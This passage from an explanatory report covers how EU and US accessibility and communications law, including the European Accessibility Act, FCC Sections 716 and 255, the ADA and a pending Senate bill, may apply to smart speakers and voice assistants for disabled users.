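Consumers can go to court or to the responsible authority, and a disability organisation can act for them with their approval. Each country sets its own penalties and must consider how many people are affected. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), Germany now has a market surveillance authority with published strategies. Sweden's regulator began its first product inspection in October 2025, but LFLegal's *European Accessibility Act EAA enforcement and implementation* reports that it covers laptops, smartphones and tablets.

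Penalties have begun elsewhere. Level Access' *EAA compliance in 2026* reports the first publicly known fines, in Czechia. In June 2026 a court in Caen gave Carrefour France six months to make its shopping website and app accessible, with a penalty for each day after that, according to PinMeTo's *EU Accessibility Act enforcement reaches major retailers*. These cases show that the act is being enforced, but the Carrefour ruling does not settle whether an Echo is a communications device.

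### US disability and communications law

American communications law fits smart speakers better because it covers equipment based on what people use it for rather than its main purpose. The Federal Communications Commission's notice *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Tentative Findings* (2026) sets out the two main duties. Under Section 716 of the Communications Act, providers and makers must ensure that internet calls, electronic messages, video calls and the equipment used for them are accessible, unless they can't do so with reasonable effort or expense. Section 255 covers traditional phone services and internet services that can both make and receive ordinary phone calls, but it requires only the accessibility a company can provide without much difficulty or expense.

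A speaker that places internet calls very probably falls under one of these sections. The duty covers communication, so it would not extend to playing music or running a quiz, although voice or text chat between players could count. Section 716 also gives some support to the argument that special devices exist, because a company can comply by relying on another firm's accessible app or equipment if customers can get it at nominal cost. If neither this nor built-in access is achievable, the product must work with equipment that disabled people commonly use, where that is achievable. A person whose speech-generating device can't wake a speaker to make a call could reasonably cite this rule in a complaint.

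Complaints can produce useful evidence. Companies must keep records of how they consulted people with disabilities, and after an informal complaint they must produce documents showing that they considered accessibility during design and testing. An outside auditor can rarely find out whether a company tested its assistant with people who have dysarthria, but the FCC could ask for such records if the assistant is used for calling.

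In July 2026 the FCC tentatively found that accessibility was still improving but that gaps remained. Disability organisations told it that some features in multipurpose devices were hard to find or switch on, and that video-call services lacked voice recognition that could turn impaired speech into understandable speech. The American Foundation for the Blind said that expensive smartphones tended to be the most accessible, so people with less money may get less benefit. In their reply, published by the American Council of the Blind, disability groups asked the FCC to state in its final findings that barriers persist, and listed the shortcomings of AI-enabled technologies as one of them.

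The Americans with Disabilities Act, the main US disability law, prohibits discrimination by employers, public bodies and businesses open to the public, but it does not set design standards for household electronics. A library that runs a quiz on a smart speaker may therefore have to offer a deaf visitor another way to take part, even if the speaker's maker does not. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act covers technology that federal agencies buy and use, not products that families buy for their homes.

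The U.S. Congress could extend the communications rules. A pending Senate bill, S. 4322, has separate parts on emerging technology and enforcement. According to a summary by Congress Docket, the bill would require the FCC to report on barriers in emerging technologies and, within two years of each report, issue accessibility rules where needed. Depending on how the FCC used this power, the rules might or might not cover a quiz on a smart speaker.
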